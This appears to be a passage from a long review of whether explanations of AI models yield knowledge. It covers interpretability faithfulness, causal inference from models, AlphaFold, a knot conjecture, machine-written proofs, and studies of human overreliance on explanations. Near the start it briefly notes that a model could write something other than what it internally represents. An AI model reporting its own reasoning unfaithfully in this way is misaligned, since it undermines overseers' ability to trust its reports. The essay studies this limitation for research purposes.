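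If this is right, it helps explain why written reasoning can be informative but incomplete. Some of what a model could report affects its answers, but much of its processing is outside what it can report. The finding doesn't show that what a model writes about itself is true, because a model could have a concept ready to express and write something else.

The lens can also miss effects because it averages over contexts. Suppose an activation raises a word's score by 2 points in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 points in the other half. Its average effect is zero, although it changes the score in every context. To find out what a representation does in a particular prompt, researchers still have to intervene on that prompt.

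The paper draws on a theory from neuroscience that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for report and reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the scientists who developed the theory, comment on the paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They discussed the work with Jack Lindsey over several rounds while Anthropic was still revising the paper, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is valuable criticism but not independent replication. *J-Space* (2026), an outside explanation of the method, reproduces one small example on an open model and notes that the result doesn't settle whether a model has experiences. The broader claims still depend mainly on Anthropic's experiments on its own models.

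### What makes a mechanistic explanation good

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards for explanations of a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. Carrying the 1 gives the same answer to 36 + 59 as Claude does, so only the second standard can show that Claude doesn't add the numbers that way.

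Ayonrinde and Jaburi say mechanistic interpretability should produce explanations that are about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace the causal steps from input to output, and can be refuted by a test. A good explanation should also be much shorter than the full list of the network's calculations, because a person understands a process by finding regularities in it. They think such explanations are possible because a network that performs well on new data has learned some of the structure of that data. They call the network's internal computation the "ur-explanation", which researchers try to extract.

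Faithfulness is a better target for an explanation than plausibility, but its requirements conflict. An account that matched every activation exactly would be as complicated as the network, and a short one has to leave things out. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and the definition doesn't specify how much mismatch is acceptable for a given purpose.

The results of Méloux and colleagues are the most serious challenge to this view. Even if Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that the ur-explanation is unique, researchers may have many short accounts that pass their tests equally well and no way to tell which is closest to it. A pragmatic response is that it may not matter which account is true if they all let people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where two formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the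 same predictions. The comparison is reassuring only if the accounts also agree about untested cases.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the project depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that successful networks learn. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The addition circuit supports the conjecture for one simple skill. Most prompts don't yield a satisfying graph, which is a reason to doubt it, although better tools could change that.

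### From an internal finding to an untested case

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast trusting a model's output because of its track record with trusting it because of the content of an explanation. In practice, the explanation needs a track record too, because a researcher who has traced how a model handles one prompt needs further evidence to say what it will do on others.

Lindsey and colleagues, for example, found the addition feature active in arithmetic problems, astronomical tables, lists of costs, and citations. In the citation, an intervention changed the last digit as they expected. This is good evidence that when the model uses the feature in a new document, it will favour the right last digit. But they don't know how the model recognises that a document calls for addition, so someone who wants to use the model on a new kind of financial table has very little evidence about whether it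 will use the feature there.

She can reduce that uncertainty by stating in advance what the model should do on new tables and then running it. If the model went wrong on 5% of such tables, the chance that it would get 60 randomly chosen ones right would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So 60 successes in a row would be good evidence of an error rate below 5%. She wouldn't need to know anything about features, but the result would apply only to tables like the ones she sampled.

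A doctor can use the internal finding to decide where else to look for errors. In the medical example, pregnancy was by far the strongest influence on the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. But preeclampsia can also develop in the weeks after a woman gives birth, so a doctor who saw the graph would have a specific reason to worry that the model might miss the condition in a patient who was no longer pregnant. She could test this by giving the model records of such patients, and by strengthening the preeclampsia features to see whether its answers improved.

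## When does an explained prediction become a scientific finding?

A doctor who wants to know whether a language model will miss preeclampsia needs a claim about the model. Most scientists who explain a model want a claim about something else, such as a disease or an exchange rate. Oh and Jin cite recent studies in neuroscience, physics, economics and other fields that use post-hoc methods for this purpose. They argue that a model and its explanation, however accurate and faithful, can't support such a claim by themselves.

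### Two approximations

Oh and Jin describe the usual practice as a chain. Let *f* be the natural process, *h* the model that developers train to imitate it, and *g* the explanation of the model. Then

*f* ← *h* ← *g*

where each arrow points from an approximation to the thing it approximates. Accuracy is the test of the first link and faithfulness the test of the second.

The two tests support different conclusions. Good predictions give a scientist reason to believe what the model predicts about *f*, and a faithful explanation gives her a correct description of *h*. But she wants a reason to believe that *f* itself has the structure the explanation describes. By "structure", Oh and Jin mean its causes, its mechanisms and what would happen if something changed. Neither test uses any information about the structure of *f*, so Oh and Jin conclude that no combination of the two results can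 establish it.

### The wrong gene

Suppose gene A causes a disease and gene B has no effect on it. One switch in the cell turns both genes on, so B is active in exactly the same people as A. Researchers train a model on 1,000 people, and it happens to learn to predict the disease from B.

| Gene A | Gene B | Disease? | Model's prediction | Source of such cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | Yes | Disease | 300 people in the study |
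| Inactive | Inactive | No | No disease | 700 people in the study |
| Active | Inactive | Yes | No disease | A laboratory silences B |
| Inactive | Active | No | Disease | A laboratory silences A |

The model's predictions are correct for all 1,000 people, and a perfectly faithful explanation shows that the model uses B and ignores A. But a biologist who concludes that B causes the disease is wrong, and she could not detect the mistake from the accuracy score or the faithfulness test.

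The last two rows would expose the error, but nobody in the study belongs to them. If a laboratory silences B in diseased animals, they stay ill, although the model predicts recovery. Silencing A also exposes the error, provided that B stays on. If A were the switch for B, silencing A would turn off both genes and the animals would recover, as the model predicts. So the biologist needs some idea of how the genes are connected before she can choose an informative experiment. Existing theory might expose the error without an experiment, for example if she knew that B's protein never reaches the diseased organ.

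Collecting more patients helps only if one gene is sometimes active without the other in nature. If one person in 10,000 had A active without B, a study of 1,000 people would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such person, and a study of 30,000 would have a 95% chance. If the genes are always active together, no number of patients is enough. Oh and Jin give a possible real example from the COVID-19 X-rays. The way staff positioned patients for the X-ray was related to the diagnosis in the same way in both datasets that DeGrave and colleagues used, so testing a model from one dataset on the other would not show that it relied on positioning.

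Training could just as easily have produced a model that used A. The biologist would then have held a true belief based on the same evidence. Oh and Jin argue that this belief would be true only by luck and would not be knowledge.

Oh and Jin also claim that the gap remains even if a model agrees with the phenomenon everywhere, because two systems can produce the same outputs in different ways. They are right about the steps inside a process, but the rest of the claim depends on what "everywhere" covers. If it includes experiments that silence genes, the model that uses B fails. A model that correctly predicted the result of every such experiment would have to be right about which genes matter, though it could still be wrong about how they cause the disease. Since Oh and Jin count what would happen under a change as part of the structure, a model that agreed perfectly with these experiments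 would have part of the structure right. Their argument is strongest when agreement is tested only on patients already observed, as it usually is.

### Strong and weak readings

On what Oh and Jin call the strong reading, a faithful explanation of a reliable model shows how the phenomenon actually works. Their argument rules out this reading. On the weak reading, the explanation is a how-possibly explanation in Sullivan's sense, meaning that it describes a possible structure worth investigating.

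They add that even the weak reading needs something from outside the chain. "The model uses B" describes only an instrument. To turn it into a serious hypothesis about the disease, scientists have to relate it to existing theory, find similar evidence in a system they already understand, or have a way to test it. Even the false hypothesis about B meets this modest requirement, because a laboratory can test it by silencing B. Scientists therefore lose little by adopting the weak reading, as long as they do the experiment.

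Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue more optimistically in *Explainable AI* that people can extract causal mechanisms from networks by combining explanation methods with causal reasoning. In one of their examples, researchers used SHAP to find the structures in a turbulent flow that most influenced a network's output, then rewarded a second program for acting on those structures, which produced a very effective strategy for controlling the flow. If acting on a structure changes the flow as expected, that is good evidence that the structure matters. But the evidence comes from the intervention, so the example supports Oh and Jin's argument as much as the optimists'. The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests, because Oh and Jin also say that scientists have to add causal reasoning.

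### Readable models can name the wrong gene

Oh and Jin write about opaque models, but much of their argument also applies to inherently interpretable ones. If the gene example used the rule "predict the disease if B is active" instead of a network, anyone could read the rule, but it would still be wrong about the cause.

Simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. Vinuesa and colleagues recommend parsimonious models, which are no more complicated than the data require, and suggest that scientists may accept some loss of accuracy to get them. But the rule about A and the rule about B are equally short and equally accurate, so we can't use parsimony to choose between them. Their historical example is also doubtful. They write that Kepler's ellipses were less accurate than Ptolemy's system, but Kepler's laws were simpler and his tables predicted the positions of the planets better than earlier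 ones had.

A developer could do better by building biological knowledge into the model. If she already knows that B can't affect the disease, she can allow only models that use A, and a faithful explanation will then name the right gene. Oh and Jin reply that the developer supplied this part of the explanation when she restricted the models. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

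The restriction also has limits, since a developer might require the model to pass from gene to protein to disease without specifying how each step works. The model could then be right about the order of the steps and wrong about the chemistry. This still seems a useful way to do science, because a biologist can use the correct steps to decide where to look for the chemistry. But Oh and Jin argue that she can't credit the model with discovering the steps it was given.

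### Protein structures without a theory of folding

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and the shape often determines what a protein does. Determining a shape by experiment is slow and expensive. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, the main public database of protein structures held about 170,000 in 2020, nearly all from experiments. By 2024 AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, had predicted more than 200 million.

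Testing persuaded scientists to accept AlphaFold2's predictions of protein shapes without an account of how the network reached them. In a 2020 competition, the organisers gave teams the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had determined but not yet published, and AlphaFold2's predictions were accurate to roughly the width of an atom for many of them. AlphaFold2 also gives a confidence estimate for each part of a structure.

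*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* finds three claims about AlphaFold plausible and argues that they can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting access to it.

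The paper keeps the first two and rejects the third. It draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that something can be known to science without being in any scientist's mind. On this view, the principle behind AlphaFold's predictions may be part of scientific knowledge even though no human can state it.

The second of the three seems the weakest. The paper defends it with the lottery example, arguing that a high success rate doesn't give anyone knowledge of a single case. But it also accepts that reliable predictions may be enough for everyday knowledge, so it needs a stricter standard for science, and science does not clearly have one. A chemist who reads a melting point from a well-tested instrument usually records it as a fact, whether or not she could derive it from theory. The paper says nobody can establish AlphaFold's reliability for unknown proteins by the usual procedures,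 but the competition did roughly that, because the teams did not know the structures. Its results are less informative about proteins very unlike any in the database.

By Oh and Jin's argument, AlphaFold2's success also can't show that it contains an opaque principle of folding, so it is premature to say that science knows one. AlphaFold2 uses sequences of related proteins from many species, and positions in the chain that change together over evolution are often close together in the folded shape. A network could use this pattern to predict the final shape without representing anything about how the chain folds.

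AlphaFold's outputs are prediction claims, even though each one describes a molecule's structure. Many of them are probably knowledge. Why the molecule folds that way is a separate question. In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge lists it among the questions AlphaFold2 leaves open, along with how to design proteins that produce a chosen effect in the body.

Later confirmation of predictions is uneven. In drug research, scientists often use a predicted structure from the database to design molecules, then test only the molecules. A molecule that works indirectly supports the part of the structure it was designed to fit. If it fails, the structure may be wrong, but there are many other reasons the molecule may have failed. Some structural biologists, including Thomas Terwilliger, argue that experimental confirmation is still necessary.

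### Finding what one expected to find

Networks have sometimes learned quantities that scientists recognise. Boge describes a network that Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek trained to distinguish particle collisions that involved a new particle from those that did not. Physicists make this distinction partly by inferring the masses of short-lived particles. When the researchers statistically removed the information about mass from the data, the network failed to sort the collisions. Boge concludes that the network must have discovered the quantity for itself.

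The experiment shows that the network needed information related to mass, but it doesn't quite show that the network calculated mass, because removing a quantity also removes anything that varies with it. Physicists could interpret the result because they already knew from theory that mass mattered, so they learned something about the network but nothing new about particles.

Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish verifying a concept that researchers suspect a network has learned from discovering one they did not expect. Verification is usually much easier, because researchers know what to look for. Oh and Jin's gap also matters least in verification, because the evidence about the world already exists. A scientist who discovers an unfamiliar concept in a network still has to collect that evidence.

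### A conjecture about knots

The best-known case of discovery comes from mathematics. In 2021 Alex Davies and other researchers at DeepMind worked with the mathematicians Marc Lackenby and András Juhász on knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot with quantities called invariants, which stay the same however one moves or stretches the loop. Some invariants come from algebra and others from the geometry of the space around the knot. Lackenby and Juhász suspected the two kinds were related, but didn't know how.

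The team trained a network to predict one algebraic invariant, the signature σ, from a list of geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, far too often for the two to be unrelated. A gradient-based attribution then indicated that three of the geometric quantities mattered most. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, which they called the slope of the knot, and noticed that it was close to twice the signature. They conjectured that for some constants *c*₁ and *c*₂, every knot *K* of the kind they were studying satisfies

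|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ vol(*K*) + *c*₂

where vol(*K*) is the volume of the space around the knot.

The conjecture agreed with several large collections of knots, but it was false. The mathematicians managed to construct knots that broke it. They then turned to another quantity that the attributions had ranked fairly high, the injectivity radius inj(*K*), which measures how narrow the space becomes at its narrowest. With it they proved that for some constant *c*,

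|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* vol(*K*) / inj(*K*)³

The mathematicians began with a vague suspicion, used the explanation to work out which quantities to combine, and confirmed the result with a proof. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so the theorem, like the finding about pancreas tissue, would stand even if the attribution had been unfaithful. The failure of the first conjecture is as important as the proof of the second, because it shows that a pattern can hold for an enormous number of examples and still be false in general.

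Duede uses this case to argue that opacity matters much less in discovery than in justification, a distinction philosophers have long made. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and nobody objects if she then tests it properly. A network can also supply ideas to test. Its opacity becomes a problem only if scientists offer its output as the reason to believe the result, without other evidence that the output is correct.

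This account works well for the knot theorem and explains why mathematicians didn't have to settle whether the attribution was faithful, but it makes discovery look a little too easy. A network is more useful than a dream because its suggestions are right more often than chance, and a laboratory that can test ten ideas a year needs to know how often. The laboratory can expect two discoveries a year if one lead in five is true, but only one a decade if the rate is one in a hundred. Researchers rarely publish the leads that failed, so nobody knows the usual rate. Opacity also obstructs discovery when no method can extract an intelligible suggestion from the network.

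### Antibiotics

In 2023 Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues reported a search for new antibiotics. They tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory for their effect on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and for damage to human cells. They trained neural networks on the results, then used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds. For each compound with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, they used an explanation method to look for a part of the molecule that would still score highly on its own. Compounds that shared such a part formed a candidate class.

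The researchers tested 283 compounds. Those in the classes that the explanations had suggested were more likely than the others to stop the bacteria. One class worked against MRSA, a strain that resists many antibiotics, and reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice.

Here the laboratory knew which of its own compounds worked but not which features to look for in the other 12 million. The explanation identified a promising family of compounds. That is more useful to chemists than just a prediction that one compound is promising, because they can keep the structure the family shares and vary the rest of the molecule to make it safer or stronger.

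The experiments confirmed that these compounds kill bacteria, and that claim no longer depends on the network. They give weaker support to the claim that the highlighted part of the molecule is responsible. Like gene B, that part might be correlated with the effect without causing it. Chemists can test this by changing only that part, then changing only the rest of the molecule. A result in mice also doesn't establish that a drug will be safe and effective in people.

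### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In a 2025 paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for chess concepts that people might not know. They looked for activation patterns present when AlphaZero chose one line of play over another. They kept a pattern only if a second network could learn it from example positions and it was unusual in human games.

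Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated each concept, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried again with new ones. All four did better the second time.

The grandmasters were already among the best players in the world, so it is impressive that they improved. But a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the result is mainly evidence that the players learned to predict AlphaZero. It is probably also evidence about chess, but that inference relies on AlphaZero's record of strong play, not on the explanation. A stricter test would measure whether the players won more games from such positions. Four players are also too few to distinguish learning a concept from getting used to an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

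The case is unusual because the players learned from examples, without being given a definition. A grandmaster may learn to recognise when a strange-looking sacrifice works without being able to say why. That is real knowledge of how to play, but it falls short of explaining the game.

### Biological hypotheses from inside a model

In 2026, Klein and colleagues published work on pancreas tissue in which they suggested that fat cells close to the islets contribute to type 2 diabetes. In January of that year, the interpretability company Goodfire described its work with Prima Mente, which had built a model of the DNA fragments that circulate in blood. The model could help detect Alzheimer's disease. The researchers studied its internal representations, found that it relied heavily on fragment length, and proposed this as a new marker of the disease.

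The two hypotheses need different kinds of confirmation. A marker only has to predict the disease in new patients, so a test on blood samples from other hospitals would be enough, even if nobody knew why the lengths differed. Since both companies benefit from a positive result, an independent group should do the test. The fat cell hypothesis is a claim about cause, and the distances Klein and colleagues measured don't settle it. The disease could bring the fat cells and islets closer together, or something else could cause both the disease and the closeness. Testing the claim would require exposing healthy islets to substances from fat cells and seeing whether the islets stop working properly.

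The evidence for each explanation includes no experiment that changed the supposed cause. They are how-possibly explanations, and the researchers obtained them through the kind of access to a model that Sullivan's critics said was necessary. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools may produce many more such proposals. If they do, the main limit on what anyone learns will be how many of them laboratories can test.

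### Machine-written proofs

Mathematicians confirm a result by having someone check the proof, not by running a laboratory experiment. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

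Some of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Most accounts put the share at about 42%. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports 300 results out of 719 manuscripts, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports checking code for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. Both figures could be right, since one problem may have several manuscripts.

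A mathematician who believes a theorem because Lean accepted the proof is trusting a program, as a doctor trusts a diagnostic model. But Lean's central checking program is small enough for experts to read, and it applies fixed rules of logic, so it doesn't matter how an AI model found the proof or whether anyone could explain it. This fits Duede's distinction well, because the discovery is opaque but the justification can be inspected.

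A proof that passes Lean's check establishes the formal statement someone wrote, which may not be the problem mathematicians had in mind. Suppose the problem is to show that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime. A correct formal version says that for every number *n* there is such a prime larger than *n*. If someone leaves out "larger than *n*", the statement becomes trivial, because *p* = 3 works for every *n*. Lean would accept a proof of this statement, but the original problem would remain unsolved. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

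The results without a Lean proof are less secure. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. In the Infobae article, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If 42% of the 372 main results have Lean proofs, about 216 do not. If even 5% of those were wrong, there would be about 11 false theorems that look just like the true ones.

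Human checking is slow. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

A machine-checked proof can also leave open whether the result is new. OpenAI had released ten earlier results in August 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported that Lean had verified every step of all ten proofs. Experts who read the paper then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without citing it properly. The proofs were still valid, but OpenAI had claimed that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade.

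A proof is usually a better explanation than a feature attribution because each step gives a reason for the next, but it helps us understand a result only if someone can follow it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. After an earlier OpenAI announcement, 28 Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding.

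Other readers did learn something from the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that he recognised one of his own methods in the solutions to two problems with nothing obvious in common. The method replaces a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. Because he already knew why it worked, he could see from the new proofs that it applied much more widely than he had thought. Checking the proofs in Lean could have confirmed that both theorems were true without showing him how widely the method applied.

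## Do explanations improve the judgement of the people who receive them?

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still leave its reader no better informed. Researchers can check whether an explanation helps by asking people whether they feel they understand the model, testing whether they can predict what it will do, or seeing whether they decide correctly when the model is wrong.

These measures can give very different results. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. One group of 100 got no explanation, and another saw the points system that a simple model used. For the other two groups, the algorithm was a neural network, explained with either Shapley values or counterfactuals about the size and length of the loan. Participants rated how well they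 knew what to change in their application and how well they could predict the algorithm's decision on a different application. They then answered two questions testing each ability.

| Explanation | Felt able to change the application (1–7) | Correct answers (out of 2) | Felt able to predict other decisions (1–7) | Correct answers (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 3.93 | 0.78 |
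| Points system | 4.84 | 1.36 | 5.02 | 1.22 |
| Shapley values | 4.46 | 0.55 | 4.31 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 4.36 | 0.56 |

Shapley values made people more confident about both changing their application and predicting other decisions, but their answers were hardly better than those of people with no explanation. Counterfactuals helped people change their application but made them worse at predicting other decisions, although they felt better at it. Common sense was little help with the questions, since the algorithm was, for example, more likely to approve a loan of €3,500 than one of €1,000. People with the points system could presumably look up many of the answers, so the comparison partly reflects how much each group was told.

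### Transparent models and unusual apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice a model's mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but the two versions' predictions matched for almost every apartment, so differences in people's judgement came from how the researchers presented the model.

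In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula best predicted the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though the model was usually more accurate than they were. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as large, gave the same result.

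The researchers suspected that people who saw the formula had too much to take in and so overlooked the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those shown the formula then corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who weren't. In the fourth, the difference returned, but it essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms.

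These participants were members of the public doing a short online task, so the result may not apply to experts. The researchers, who were looking for flaws, used the formula to work out where the model would fail, but seeing the formula made the flaw harder to notice for participants who were busy pricing apartments. More complicated formulas are also harder to use. In a study of 1,000 people, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* that people worked out a model's output less accurately as the number of operations rose.

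### Better judgement or more agreement?

Accepting a model's wrong advice is called overreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines it more strictly, as switching from one's own correct first answer to the model's wrong one. An explanation that makes all advice more convincing will increase overreliance, but it may still raise average accuracy if the advice is usually right.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that this could account for earlier successes. In one study they reviewed, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with a model and its explanations, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would have improved their score, whether or not they understood the model.

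Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They had 1,626 people judge beer reviews, book reviews or questions from a law school admission test. On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the model was 84% accurate. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model's answer did not change this significantly (88%). Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence on any of the three tasks, even when a human expert wrote the explanations.

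When the model was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the law questions. It made them about 5% more accurate on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the model's mistakes in those reviews without help. People also liked some explanations that did not help them. For beer reviews, 70% found the model's assistance useful when it included an expert's explanations, compared with 57% when it showed only the model's confidence.

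Explanations can leave people's average accuracy unchanged while making it depend more on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right in 84% of cases at one hospital. Without explanations, people decide correctly in 95% of the cases where the model is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. With explanations, the figures are 97% and 40%. People get about 88% of cases right either way. But if these rates hold at another hospital where the model is right only half the time, people will get 72.5% of cases right without explanations and 68.5% with them.

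### Clinicians and a biased model

Doctors might do better than online volunteers, because they know which reasons make medical sense. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients without help and six with a model's predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

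| Help | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm. The confidence interval for their effect ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than without the model. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician who sees a highlighted bone still has to work out that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. A sentence saying that the model had relied on age might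 have worked better.

These results matter for justification because an explanation is evidence that a prediction is correct only if it tends to look different when the prediction is wrong. Suppose a model is right about 80% of patients, and its explanations look sensible for 90% of its correct predictions. If they also look sensible for 80% of its wrong predictions, a doctor who sees a sensible explanation should raise her confidence only from 80% to 82%. If they look sensible for 20% of the wrong ones, she should raise it to 95%. In the first case, a doctor who becomes nearly certain isn't justified in her extra confidence, even if the diagnosis is correct. So even if Holm's Explanation View is right that a clinician needs an explanation, having one isn't enough to justify her confidence.

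Other clinical studies give similar results. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. A model's suggestions strongly influenced them, but adding a simple explanation did not increase the influence. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with whether the explanations changed their prescriptions. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with a model's predictions and 88.5% accurate when they also saw saliency maps. The last increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

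Whether a positive result shows better judgement depends on the study's design. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, so it can't distinguish explanations that help clinicians assess advice from those that merely persuade them to accept it. Many studies don't measure either effect, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* finds that researchers in that field seldom evaluate outcomes for clinicians.

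The broadest evidence is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, as summarised in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026). People working with AI often did better than people alone, but on average they did not beat the better of the two working separately. The combination did significantly worse than the better one on prediction tasks, while the effect was positive for creative tasks such as writing or making images. Neither explanations nor displays of confidence reliably improved the combined performance.

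### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday objects such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how the objects worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People can easily think they could explain an object because it is familiar or because they can see its parts.

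A list of Shapley values may create the same illusion, because it shows the parts of a decision without showing how they combine. John-Mathews's results fit this account, though he didn't ask participants to explain the algorithm and then rate themselves again. Rozenblit and Keil's experiment suggests that users could counter the illusion with little effort by trying to predict the model's next few outputs before relying on an explanation.

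Language models make fluent explanations much easier to produce. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a conversational assistant that answered questions about a model. People who used the assistant understood the model better and trusted it more, but both groups relied too much on the model's advice. Overreliance was worse when the assistant used a language model. The paper suggests a possible cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do.

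In another 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or its explanation was inconsistent. An inconsistency is useful because readers can notice it without already knowing the answer.

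The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools could give whole research communities similar illusions and lead them to produce more research while understanding less. Scientists who use the tools may overestimate how deeply they understand a phenomenon. They may also believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, or treat the tools as objective even though the tools reflect the assumptions of their developers and data.

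Their warning applies to the biologist whose accurate model used the wrong gene. If her colleagues used the same kind of model on the same kind of data, their agreement would make her false conclusion seem better supported than it was. But Messeri and Crockett are extrapolating from research on how people think and from the history and sociology of science. They did not measure how adopting these tools affects scientists' understanding, and the knot theorem shows that the harm they warn of isn't inevitable.

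### When explanations reduce overreliance

People may ignore an explanation because reading it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies in which 731 people tried to solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance on the advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easy to check. Overreliance also fell when people could earn more money for correct answers.

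This helps explain the other results. Highlighted words in a beer review don't save much work, because a careful reader still has to read the rest of the review to know whether the highlights are representative. A heat map can take more medical and technical knowledge to check than the diagnosis itself. But anyone can check in seconds whether a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall.

*Critical Engagement*, by the philosophers James Lim, Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu, makes a broader case for transparency. In their example, a doctor prefers one treatment and a model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. With an opaque model, she would have had to choose between overriding a more accurate model and abandoning her own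 judgement without knowing what was wrong with it.

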